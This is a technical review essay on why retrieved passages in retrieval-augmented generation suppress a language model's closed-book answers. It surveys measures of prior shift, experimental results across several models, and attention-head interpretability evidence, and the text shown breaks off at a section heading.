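# Why retrieved text suppresses a language model's prior: candidate mechanisms and the limits of behavioural evidence

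## Retrieval, the model's prior and how a shift is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages of text and adds them to a language model's prompt before the model answers a question. The passages can supply facts that were missing from the model's training data or have changed since training. But a model that answers a question correctly from its weights, the numbers fixed in training, often stops giving that answer once a passage is added to the prompt. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) puts the rate at over 60% even for irrelevant passages, citing experiments on six models by Cheng and colleagues (2024). To explain this loss, one must first establish what the model would have answered without the passage, and then measure how far the passage shifted it from that answer.

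### A worked prompt

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) uses this example question: who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967? Suppose the model correctly answers Jimi Hendrix without retrieved text.

A retriever is a search program that scores the passages in a database against the question. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) divides retrievers into sparse and dense. Sparse retrievers count shared words and give rare words more weight. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors, then rank the passages by the dot product of their vectors with the question's, so a passage can score well without sharing a word with the question. Yeh and Li used a dense retriever, Contriever, on a database of about 1.4 trillion tokens cut into 256-word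 chunks, and kept the top 20 chunks for each question.

One chunk for the guitar question names Hendrix and mentions the burning guitar, and Yeh and Li label it relevant. Another scores well because it matches the festival, Monterey Pop, and the year, 1967, but it doesn't mention Hendrix or help answer the question, so they label it distracting. For comparison, they use random passages from the search results for other questions, in this case a note on the casting of Warren Beatty's first film.

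The system then joins an instruction, one or more passages and the question into a prompt. The instruction might be to answer with the help of the passage below. The model's continuation of the prompt is its answer. An experimenter can ask the same question closed-book by deleting the passages and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

### The parts of the model that matter here

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from them and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Attention heads and feed-forward layers both add their outputs to it.

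An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It assigns a weight to the current position and each earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and outputs the weighted sum of what it reads at those positions. In the guitar prompt, a head working at the last token could put most of its weight on "Hendrix" in the passage and copy the name to that last position.

A feed-forward layer processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the layer as a key-value memory, in which each unit responds to a pattern in the incoming vector by adding a stored vector to the residual stream. Many researchers think these layers store much of a model's factual knowledge.

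After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by a matrix that yields one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Since the stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too, with a contribution from every head and every feed-forward layer. (The model rescales the stream just before this step, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, so the contributions add up exactly only if one holds the rescaling fixed.) A function named softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities:

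p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A language model uses the softmax function to turn its scores for possible next tokens into probabilities, which are all positive and add up to one. Attention heads use the same function to set their weights. In both cases, a larger share for one token leaves less for the rest.

### Prior and prior shift

A model's prior is the set of probabilities it gives to possible answers when it gets the question with no retrieved text (closed-book). The prior answer is the answer it gives in that condition. If the retrieved text states a different answer, that is the context answer. *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which the model is asked for the capital of Ireland. Its prior answer is Dublin, but a sentence in the prompt says the capital is Rome.

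The prior shift is the change in the model's answer probabilities when retrieved text is added to the prompt. For a question q and retrieved text c, it is the change from p(a | q), the prior probability of each answer a, to p(a | c, q). In statistics, the similar term "prior probability shift" has a different meaning, a change in class frequencies between training and test data. *Comments on Friedman's Method for Class Distribution Estimation* (2024) traces that term to Storkey.

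The prior also depends on the wording of the prompt around the question. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports a test of six models with no facts supplied. The answers scored 0.299 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer that runs from 0 to 1, when the instruction allowed the models to use their own knowledge. The score was 0.035 when the instruction was to use only the supplied facts. An experimenter who measures the prior with the permissive wording and the retrieval condition with the strict one will therefore measure the effect of the instruction together with that of the passage. The wording has to be the same in both conditions, and it should leave the model free to answer from its weights, because otherwise there is hardly any prior to shift.

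### Three measures

The simplest measure is the change in accuracy on questions that the model answers correctly closed-book. Yeh and Li call such questions "easy" and classify them separately for each model. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) counts the cases in which a model is right without context but wrong with retrieval, and calls them "Parametric Memory Suppression". This measure requires only the answer text, so it works on any commercial model.

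Measuring a shift by the change in accuracy when a passage is added has two weaknesses. First, a model that answers correctly once may have been lucky, and it would get some of those questions wrong if asked again, even without a passage. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, guard against this by keeping only multiple-choice questions that all five of their models answer correctly at least 80% of the time, which left 86 of 142 usable questions. Second, accuracy changes only when the model's top answer changes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a context that lowers an answer's probability from 95% to 51%. The model still gives the same answer, so its accuracy stays the same.

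The change in probability detects that case. Measuring it requires a provider that reports probabilities, and some care over what counts as the answer. The probability of an answer with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each taken given the tokens before it. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) scores two complete answers this way and then rescales the two probabilities to sum to one. Longer answers tend to score lower simply because they are longer, so *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) averages the log-probability over tokens. "Hendrix" and "Jimi Hendrix" are the same answer, so if a measure tracks only one of them, a change of phrasing can look like a loss of the fact.

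The third measure is the change in log-odds. The odds of an answer with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. Suppose the prior answer falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when a passage enters the prompt:

- closed-book: ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20
- with the passage: ln(0.3 / 0.7) = −0.85
- shift: −3.04 (from the unrounded figures)

In plain odds, 9 to 1 has become 3 to 7, a fall by a factor of 21.

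Log-odds are better than probabilities for comparing questions, because the effect of a fixed logit change on probability depends heavily on the starting point. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. The same 21-fold fall in odds lowers an answer's probability from 0.99 to about 0.83, from 0.5 to about 0.05, or from 0.1 to about 0.005. These are losses of roughly 17, 45 and 9 percentage points, so someone comparing probabilities would conclude that the passage suppressed the second answer most. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that if one token's logit changes by c and the others stay the same, that token's log-odds change by exactly c, wherever they started.

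Log-odds still don't directly measure the model's internal computation, because a passage usually changes many logits at once. They are also unstable when the probability is near 0 or 1, where a tiny error in the probability produces a large error in the log-odds. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) adds one millionth to each probability to keep the values finite.

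The figures above compare the prior answer with all other answers combined. When the passage states a context answer, researchers more often compare the prior answer with that answer alone, using ln(p(prior answer) / p(context answer)). For single-token answers, this equals the difference between the two logits, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out, because the softmax denominator cancels. When a passage has no context answer, as is usual for random passages, only the comparison with all other answers is possible.

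Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the change in the whole distribution over answers. Their persuasion score is the sum over answers of p(a | c, q) · ln[p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]. It is zero when the context changes nothing and grows as the two distributions diverge. It measures the size of a shift but not which answers gained or lost probability. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) separates the part of the shift that any added text would cause from the part due to the text's relevance.

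### Four ways to lose the prior answer

Probability lost by the prior answer can go to the context answer, to some other wrong answer, or to abstention, meaning "unknown" or a refusal to answer. It can also spread over many answers, which leaves a flatter distribution with no clear replacement.

Suppose a passage wrongly credits the burning guitar to Pete Townshend. The table's numbers are invented, and in every case the probability of the prior answer, Hendrix, falls from 0.90 to 0.30. In the rows for the context answer, another wrong answer and abstention, only that option's logit has risen, and the probabilities of all the other options have shrunk in proportion. In the flatter case, all the gaps between logits have narrowed by the same factor.

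| Case | Hendrix | Townshend | Another wrong answer | Abstention | All remaining answers | Shift in log-odds, Hendrix against all others | Shift in log-odds, Hendrix against Townshend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | | |
| Context answer | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.0 | −4.2 |
| Another wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
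| Abstention | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.00 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| Flatter distribution | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −3.0 | −2.3 |

The log-odds of Hendrix against all other answers are the same in every case. The log-odds of Hendrix against Townshend single out the context answer, but they don't change when the model abstains, because abstention reduces the probability of both names by the same proportion. The persuasion score is about 1.8 for each of the three cases in which one answer takes over. Accuracy does worst with the flatter distribution, because if the remaining 0.40 is spread over a dozen or so minor answers, Hendrix is still the most likely single answer and a model that always outputs its top choice is still correct.

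Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any disturbance that flattens a model's predictions towards uniform guessing also changes the logit difference between two chosen answers. A shift of −2.3 in the difference measured against Townshend may therefore not be caused by the passage's support for Townshend. The remedy is to examine each answer's probability as well as the difference.

Published tallies rarely separate all four outcomes. Du and colleagues sort answers into the original answer, the context answer and neither. Luo and colleagues use similar categories, with an "other" class that includes empty and malformed outputs. Yeh and Li use correct, incorrect and abstain, which separates abstentions but combines the context answer with other errors. When they gave Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, a distracting passage with quiz questions it had answered correctly closed-book, it answered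 8.5% correctly and 29.7% incorrectly, and abstained on 61.8%. Accuracy alone would not show that most of the drop came from abstentions, and a reader might assume that the passage had misled the model.

Abstention and flattening both look like uncertainty, but entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution is spread, helps to separate them. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) found that output entropy rises as distracting text accumulates in the prompt, which means the distribution flattens. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that trained refusals have low entropy, because the model puts nearly all its probability on "I don't know", just as it would on a confidently stated fact.

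### Five candidate mechanisms

Researchers have proposed several causes for these shifts, and Yeh and Li caution that outputs alone cannot tell use of the evidence from suppressed knowledge or refusal. The candidates are:

1. Attention drawn to the text: attention heads put weight on the retrieved tokens and copy from them, which raises the logits of words in the passage.
2. Weaker recall: the added text disturbs the steps that bring the fact out of the model's weights, so the prior answer's own logit falls.
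3. Length, position and filler: a longer prompt leaves less attention for the tokens of the question, whatever the extra text is about.
4. Weighing of evidence: the model treats the passage as evidence and moves its probabilities according to how strong the prior was and how reliable the passage appears.
5. Learned deference or abstention: training has taught the model to follow supplied text, or to decline when that text lacks the answer, even if it could still recall the fact.

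## How large the shift is and when it appears

In published tests, models stop giving anywhere from under 3% to over 95% of their prior answers when text is added to the prompt. The share depends on the added text, the fact being tested, the model, the wording of the prompt and what the researcher chooses to count.

### Four kinds of text

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, gave an early general account. They first asked each model about single facts and kept only those it answered correctly closed-book. They then built passages that stood in one of four relations to a known fact. Their illustration uses the fact that the earth is spherical:

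- Supportive: the passage repeats that the earth is spherical.
- Complementary: the passage states that Z-man was born on earth, and the question asks for the shape of the planet Z-man was born on. The model needs both the passage and the known fact.
- Conflicting: the passage states that the earth is flat.
- Irrelevant: the passage states that the earth orbits the sun.

The resulting test set, EchoQA, draws on four older datasets covering biology, general facts and common sense. Its questions are multiple choice, with "unknown" as an option. The basic instruction was to combine the given information with the model's own knowledge, so the models were allowed to answer from their weights.

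On the biology questions, all six models did not use their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites this figure for irrelevant passages in every subject, but the original finding is narrower. With irrelevant passages and the basic instruction, the GPT and Llama models answered up to 80% of the commonsense questions correctly.

What replaced the prior answer depended on the text. Given conflicting passages on general facts, the models mostly switched to the context answer and abstained in only 2% to 7% of cases. Apart from o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, few models kept the prior answer in more than 10% of the cases where they chose one of the two. Irrelevant passages mostly led to abstentions.

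The table gives the percentage of "unknown" answers. The first two columns of figures come from biology questions in the complementary condition, and the last two from general-fact questions with irrelevant text.

| Model | No text | Complementary text | Irrelevant text | Irrelevant text, model told to state its own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 65.8 | 46.1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 59.9 | 50.4 | 0.5 |
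| GPT-4o-mini | 46.1 | 76.1 | 48.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 23.9 | 62.7 | 55.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.1 | 58.5 | 50.4 | 4.8 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 40.3 | 81.3 | 80.6 | 4.6 |

Complementary text raised abstentions by 23 to 41 percentage points in five models and lowered them by 20 points in o1. These figures need some care because the biology questions concern invented species, so a model without text can only infer an answer, often from the species' name. One question asks about the prey of the animal that shares a roost with *Myotis lucifralis*, an invented bat. Without text, Llama 3.1-70B inferred the answer from a real bat with a similar name and correctly chose a family of moths. With a passage that named the roost-mate, it wrote that the passage gave no diet for that species and chose "unknown". Cheng and colleagues read 200 cases in which this model succeeded without text and failed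 with it, and found that in 93.5% it had relied on the passage and the answer options.

Complementary text can therefore stop a model from reasoning with its stored knowledge, which is different from losing a stored fact. This may also explain o1's result, since o1 abstained in two-thirds of cases without text, and the passage then supplied part of the information needed to answer.

Two stronger instructions recovered some of the lost answers. One told the model to rely on its own knowledge, and the other to write that knowledge out before answering. With irrelevant text, the second instruction cut abstentions to below 5% in every model and raised accuracy to about 80% in most. Questions normally had two named options besides "unknown", so guessing between them would have given about 50%. Most of the facts were therefore still available while the irrelevant text was in the prompt. But the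 instruction also told the model that it had the knowledge, which by itself discourages abstention. Recovery was weaker with conflicting text. On science and general facts, few models kept the prior answer more than 60% of the time under any instruction.

Overall, irrelevant text suppressed the prior less than complementary or conflicting text did. The irrelevant text still had to match the type of question, so a passage for a question about someone's occupation had to be about occupations. The effect also depended on how the researchers created a conflict. When they added a false property to a known species, models kept the prior answer less than 10% of the time in most cases. When they only deleted the true property from the species' profile, using the same basic instruction, models kept the prior answer up to 60% of the time in some cases.

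Supportive text did little harm. The three models tested with it answered 93% to 99% of single-fact questions correctly, but these scores cannot show whether the models used the passage or their weights.

Models also differ in what they do with text that lacks the answer. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave two older models one irrelevant passage and asked them to choose between their prior answer, an answer drawn from the passage, and "uncertain". ChatGPT chose "uncertain" 72.0% of the time and its prior answer 9.8%. Llama2-7B chose the answer from the passage 92.4% of the time and its prior answer 6.3%, so it almost never abstained.

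### Contradicting text in the older studies

Two earlier experiments on contradicting text seem to disagree. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) swapped a name in each passage. For example, in a passage stating that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917, they changed only Germany, to Taiwan. Their main model was T5, fine-tuned to answer questions from retrieved passages. They kept the questions it answered correctly with the original passage, then counted how often it still gave the original answer after the swap. This filter differs from a closed-book test because the original passage contained the answer.

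Xie and colleagues asked each model for an answer and a paragraph supporting it, then had ChatGPT write a fluent paragraph supporting a different answer. They discarded questions if an automatic check found that either paragraph failed to support its answer, or if the model changed its answer when shown its own paragraph. They then gave each model two paragraphs that contradicted its prior answer. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, ChatGPT kept its prior answer in only 3.7% of the cases where it chose between the two answers. The other seven models kept theirs in 1.7% to 15.8%. Some models kept their prior answers more often on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning. Vicuna-7B did so 44.9% of the time.

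*Three Regimes* summarises the disagreement as 47% of answers held in the first experiment against 96% of contexts followed in the second. The 96% matches ChatGPT's result on PopQA. The 47% is hard to square with the main results of Longpre and colleagues, which vary too much for one figure to represent them. As a share of original and swapped answers together, T5 gave the original answer:

- 29.5% of the time on questions from its training set
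- 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training
- 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not
- 9.3% on questions about news articles.

The largest T5 models reached 50% or more on the first two sets. This ratio excludes the many replies that matched neither answer.

### Newer models and a single contradicting sentence

*Three Regimes* sorted 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by the monthly Wikipedia page views of each question's subject. For each question, it built one sentence asserting a false answer of the right type, such as the wrong director for a film. It then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick in several conditions.

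In the single-passage condition, the prompt held only the false sentence and the question. In the prior-commitment condition, the model's closed-book answer appeared as its own earlier turn. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the false sentence and repeated the question. A further test on 100 of the questions varied only the instruction. One version told the model to answer only from the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

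The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence alone, least-viewed subjects | Sentence alone, most-viewed subjects | After own answer, least-viewed subjects | After own answer, most-viewed subjects | Told to use own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
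| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When given only the sentence, four of the five models followed it almost every time, however well known the subject. Llama followed it less often, partly because some sentences were absurd, such as one that made an Assyrian king the father of the American politician Rand Paul. But most of the sentences it didn't follow concerned questions it had answered correctly closed-book.

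These rates cover all 450 questions, including those the model had got wrong. Closed-book accuracy ran from 39.6% for DeepSeek to 62.0% for GPT-5.5, so many of the switches abandoned an answer that was already wrong and did not lower accuracy. The study split its results by closed-book correctness in another condition, where the prompt only told the model what it had answered earlier. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when it had been right and 98.3% when it had been wrong, so including the questions it had got wrong hardly matters for this model. Llama followed the false sentence 56.6% of the time when it had been right and 83.0% when it had been wrong.

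With prior commitment, models were less likely to follow the sentence when its subject was more popular. In a regression, each 2.7-fold increase in the subject's page views lowered the odds of following the sentence by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Gemini's gradient was small and disappeared when the analysis treated replies that gave neither answer as a separate outcome. DeepSeek gave neither answer in about a quarter of its replies, so its low rates of following the sentence overstate how often it kept the prior answer. The number of edits to a subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, did not help predict resistance to the sentence once the regression included page views.

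GPT-5.5 also followed the false sentence more often when the prompt reported the earlier answer in a single message (98.2% overall) than when the answer had its own earlier turn (84.0%). However, only the conversational version included a warning that a new source disagreed, which could itself have made the models more cautious. Including the earlier answer also put the prior answer in the prompt, where a model could copy it without recalling anything from its weights. Copying alone would not easily produce the popularity gradient, though, since the answer was in the prompt for both obscure and famous subjects.

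The instruction had the largest effect. Every model gave the false answer essentially 100% of the time when told to use only the document. The rate dropped to between 6% and 71%, depending on the model, when they were told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still in the prompt. Under this second instruction, the models again gave the false answer less often for more popular subjects. Claude's rate fell from 11.8% for the least-viewed third of subjects to zero for the most-viewed third, and Llama's fell from 55.9% to 27.3%. The second instruction also warned of errors, so the test cannot separate the effect of permission to use the weights from that of doubt about the document. Still, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini could produce most of their prior answers despite a sentence that they otherwise followed almost without exception.

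### Does coherence reconcile the older results?

*Three Regimes* proposes sorting such experiments into three situations. In the first, the model sees one source. In the second, its prior answer explicitly competes with the source. In the third, the task specifies which of the two to use. The paper places both older experiments in the first situation and attributes the gap between them to coherence. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer, which doesn't happen in a freshly written paragraph.

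The best evidence for this comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested the same models on passages with swapped names and on freshly written paragraphs. With swapped names, the models, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2, tended to keep their prior answers even though they were told to answer from the passage. One passage made London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. With freshly written paragraphs, the same models switched to the passage's answer. But these paragraphs also offered more support for the false answer. One that named Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France cited an official government website and mentioned a royal palace. Coherence and the amount of apparent evidence therefore changed together.

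Coherence also cannot explain the variation within the older study, which used the same name-swapping method throughout. T5's rate was 27.1% when the answer had appeared in its training data and 1.5% when it had not. The rate was also lower when the training passages contained the answer more often. After Longpre and colleagues added swapped passages to the training data, the rate was 2.6% or lower on every question set. The rate on familiar answers rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

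*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) supports the same conclusion. It also replaced the original answers with substitutes, but it tested a model trained to read many passages at once. That model kept the original answer less than 3.6% of the time on one question set and less than 8.5% on another. *Three Regimes* attributes this to the volume of evidence, which it argues turns the second situation into the first. That argument requires treating the experiment by Longpre and colleagues as an example of the second situation, although *Three Regimes* had already used it as an example of the first.

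*Three Regimes* acknowledges that its experiment did not vary coherence. Its explanation is partly right. Coherence probably affects whether a model follows a passage, but so does what the model learned about passages in training. The two older experiments also differ in their models, filters and answer formats, so nobody can attribute the whole gap between them to one cause.

### Losses when retrieval is meant to help

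The experiments described so far mostly used false or irrelevant text. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* measured losses in a system built to find the right answer. It tested eleven models on chemistry questions that require up to four linked facts. Each model could run up to five searches, refining its query between them. Average accuracy rose from 37.2% without retrieval to 80.9% with it.

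After retrieval, models gave wrong answers to an average of 6.7% of the questions they had answered correctly closed-book. The rate was highest for Mistral Large, at 14.1% (about 54 of 383 questions), followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 11.7%. It was 3.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (about 16 of 475) and 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

This measure understates the shift because it counts no loss when a model ignores the knowledge stored in its weights but finds the same answer in a passage. Some of the loss may also come from the instruction, in the final step, to answer strictly from the retrieved passages. The study suggests three causes but did not test them against one another: training that favours supplied text, uncertainty from conflicting or fragmentary evidence, and an early bad search that causes errors in the later reasoning.

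Small models lose far more. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on general-knowledge questions. Retrieval overturned 42% to 64% of the answers that they had given correctly closed-book. The losses were large even when Pandey made sure that the first passage contained the answer:

| Model size (parameters) | Known answers lost with ordinary retrieval | Known answers lost with a passage containing the answer |
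|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 57.0% |
| 3 billion | 53.6% | 45.6% |
| 7 billion | 51.2% | 41.6% |

The difference between the two columns was statistically significant only at 7 billion parameters. The scoring counted a correct answer inside a longer sentence as wrong, but such formatting problems accounted for only 7% to 8% of errors when the passage contained the answer, too few to explain the losses.

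Allowing the 3-billion-parameter model to use its own knowledge did not help either. On 200 questions, it scored 19.5% without text, 12.0% when told to answer from the retrieved text, and 12.5% when told to use the text only if it helped. The sample is small, but for this model the drop in accuracy seems to involve more than following an instruction.

### Regularities and exceptions

A mechanism, or a combination of them, has to fit these patterns:

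- Contradicting text usually moves a model to the context answer, while text without an answer often leads to abstention. Llama2-7B instead took answers from irrelevant text, and o1 rarely abstained because of it.
- Well-known facts resist better, but for most of the newer models this appears only when the prompt also contains their earlier answer or tells them to use their own knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows little of it even after prior commitment.
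- Instructions can restore many prior answers while the text stays in the prompt. They work much less well for DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, and hardly at all for Pandey's 3-billion-parameter model.
- Newer models are not immune. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 followed a lone false sentence about 99% and 98% of the time.

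## Attention drawn to the retrieved text

In a standard transformer, only attention heads move information between positions, so a passage can affect the answer only through them. The attention account is more specific. It holds that heads that would have brought a stored fact to the final position bring words from the passage there instead. This involves three separate claims:

- When a passage enters the prompt, the final position takes less information from the subject of the question and more from the passage.
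- That change causes the model to give the context answer instead of its prior answer.
- The same process explains why models also lose prior answers when the passage is irrelevant.

The evidence that attention moves to the retrieved passage is fairly strong. There is also good evidence that attention heads can determine which of two answers a model gives, but it comes mostly from small models and short false statements. When the retrieved text is irrelevant, copying explains some of the wrong answers but not the abstentions.

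### How a fact reaches the final position

According to *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), a model recalls a fact in two steps. Given the closed-book prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", feed-forward layers in the lower part of the model first add facts about the Space Needle to the vector at its tokens. Attention heads then extract the requested fact and carry it to the final position, where it raises the logit of "Seattle".

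*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identified two such heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. When the prompt asks for a country's capital, both heads carry the country's name to the final position. One also does part of the recall, because its output already favours the names of capitals. The other's output does not favour capitals, and this head is also active in tasks that a model can solve from the prompt alone. A single head can therefore take part in both recall and copying.

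The layers that contribute most to factual recall vary between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in models based on Qwen, a family of open models from Alibaba, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the subject's last token than feed-forward layers do.

A passage gives the attention heads other text to attend to. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced the order in which GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model, uses the parts of a prompt. Their prompts stated, for example, that the capital of France is Rome, and then asked for the capital of France. They stopped the last token from attending to one part of the prompt at a time, in a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In the early to middle layers, the last token depended on the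 relation in the question ("capital of") and, slightly later, on its subject ("France"). In the middle to late layers, it drew on the passage's mentions of France and Rome.

When the prompt also contained a sentence giving the correct capital, GPT-2 XL chose that answer 97.6% of the time. It copied "Paris" from that sentence and no longer extracted it from the subject. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model produced it in the same way.

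Copying also seems to need less of the network than recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested Qwen3.5-9B, which mixes standard attention layers with linear attention layers, which need less compute. It removed all layers after a chosen point and took the answer from those that remained. Performance on knowledge tasks improved gradually as more layers were kept, but finding an item in the prompt stayed at chance level until layer 19, a standard attention layer, was included and raised the score from 0 to 0.67. The first 24 of the model's 32 layers were enough for 94% of its full retrieval score but only 47% of its knowledge score.

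### Does attention move from the question to the passage?

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, ran what they describe as the first study of this kind in a retrieval setting. They tested two open models, Meta's Llama-2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, on 1,209 facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote a short passage that contained the correct answer exactly once. A short companion paper, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), covers the same models and facts. Both papers used three methods.

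Causal mediation analysis measures how much one internal activation matters by damaging the input and then repairing that activation alone. The researchers first run the model normally and store its activations. They then corrupt part of the prompt, which lowers the probability of the correct answer. Finally, they repeat the corrupted run with one stored activation put back. The indirect effect of that activation is the resulting gain:

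indirect effect = p(answer | corrupted prompt, activation restored) − p(answer | corrupted prompt)

In Llama-2, the feed-forward layers at the last token of the question's subject had an average indirect effect of 0.2 when the model answered without a passage and 0.0375 when it was given one. Wadhwa and colleagues concluded that the models hardly use their stored knowledge when a passage is present, though they ran this test on only 50 prompts because it is slow.

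That conclusion is too strong, because the closed-book test corrupted only the subject, while the test with a passage corrupted the passage as well. Restoring one activation at the subject undoes a smaller share of the corruption in the second test, so the indirect effect could shrink even if the model still recalled the fact.

The second method, attention contribution, measures the size of what attention carries from one token to the last position. Most layers carried almost nothing from the subject, so the researchers compared only the largest 5% of contributions. The table shows the averages of those contributions.

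| Source of the contribution | Llama-2 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the question, closed-book | 9.0 | 72.6 |
| Subject of the question, with a passage | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| Answer in the passage | 7.1 | 20.9 |

Adding a passage reduced the subject's contribution by more than a third in Llama-2 and by 85% in Phi-2. The answer token then contributed more than the subject in both models, though only about 1.3 times as much in Llama-2. Any added text would cause some of this reduction, because attention weights sum to one.

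A large contribution may not affect the answer, so the researchers also used attention knockout, which blocks attention from one token to another. It sets the raw attention score to minus infinity, so the weight is zero after the softmax and the remaining weights grow so that they still sum to one. When the prompt included a passage, blocking attention from the last token to the question's subject lowered the answer's probability by less than 5% in both models.

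The two papers disagree on the comparison. Wadhwa and colleagues report drops of 20% in Llama-2 and 25% in Phi-2 when they blocked the answer token in the passage. Ghosh and colleagues give the same two figures for blocking the subject with no passage supplied. Ghosh and colleagues also report that the indirect effect fell about tenfold in Llama-2 and 35-fold in Phi-2, whereas Wadhwa and colleagues report a fivefold fall for Llama-2. The papers agree on the direction of every change, but the sizes are unreliable.

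A small effect from blocking the question's subject does not prove that the model stopped recalling the fact. *Dissecting Recall* warns that knockouts miss information that has already leaked to other positions, so later words in the question might still carry the information needed to recall the fact. A passage about the Space Needle will also normally name it, and the model could recall the city from that mention. Jin and colleagues similarly found that when GPT-2 XL gave its prior answer despite a false sentence, blocking attention to the subject's name in that sentence made the prior answer less likely.

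Both papers also used only passages that stated the correct answer. They provide good evidence that the final position draws on the passage. However, they cannot show that this makes a model abandon its prior answer, because recall and copying would have given the same result.

### Does the move cause the new answer?

Testing whether attention to the retrieved text suppresses the prior requires a passage that contradicts the prior answer. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with the wrong capitals. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Since a logit is a sum of contributions, they could calculate how much each attention head added to the logits for "Warsaw" and "London". They looked for memory heads, which favour the prior answer, and in-context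 heads, which favour the context answer.

Yu and colleagues multiplied the output of one memory head in Pythia-1.4b, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, by −0.7. The share of prior answers fell from 43% to 4%, and the share of context answers rose from 26% to 86.2%. The negative multiplier makes the head act against the answer it used to support, which is a stronger intervention than switching the head off. The result shows that this head can control the answer, but a retrieved passage need not act on the head in the same way.

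The reverse was much harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the rate of prior answers only to 50%. The head also favoured geographical words in general. When the researchers applied the same changes to CounterFact, a set of facts from many subjects, the model gave both the prior answer and the context answer less often. The component was specialised in geography and was not a general switch between memory and context.

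#### Attention that suppresses copying

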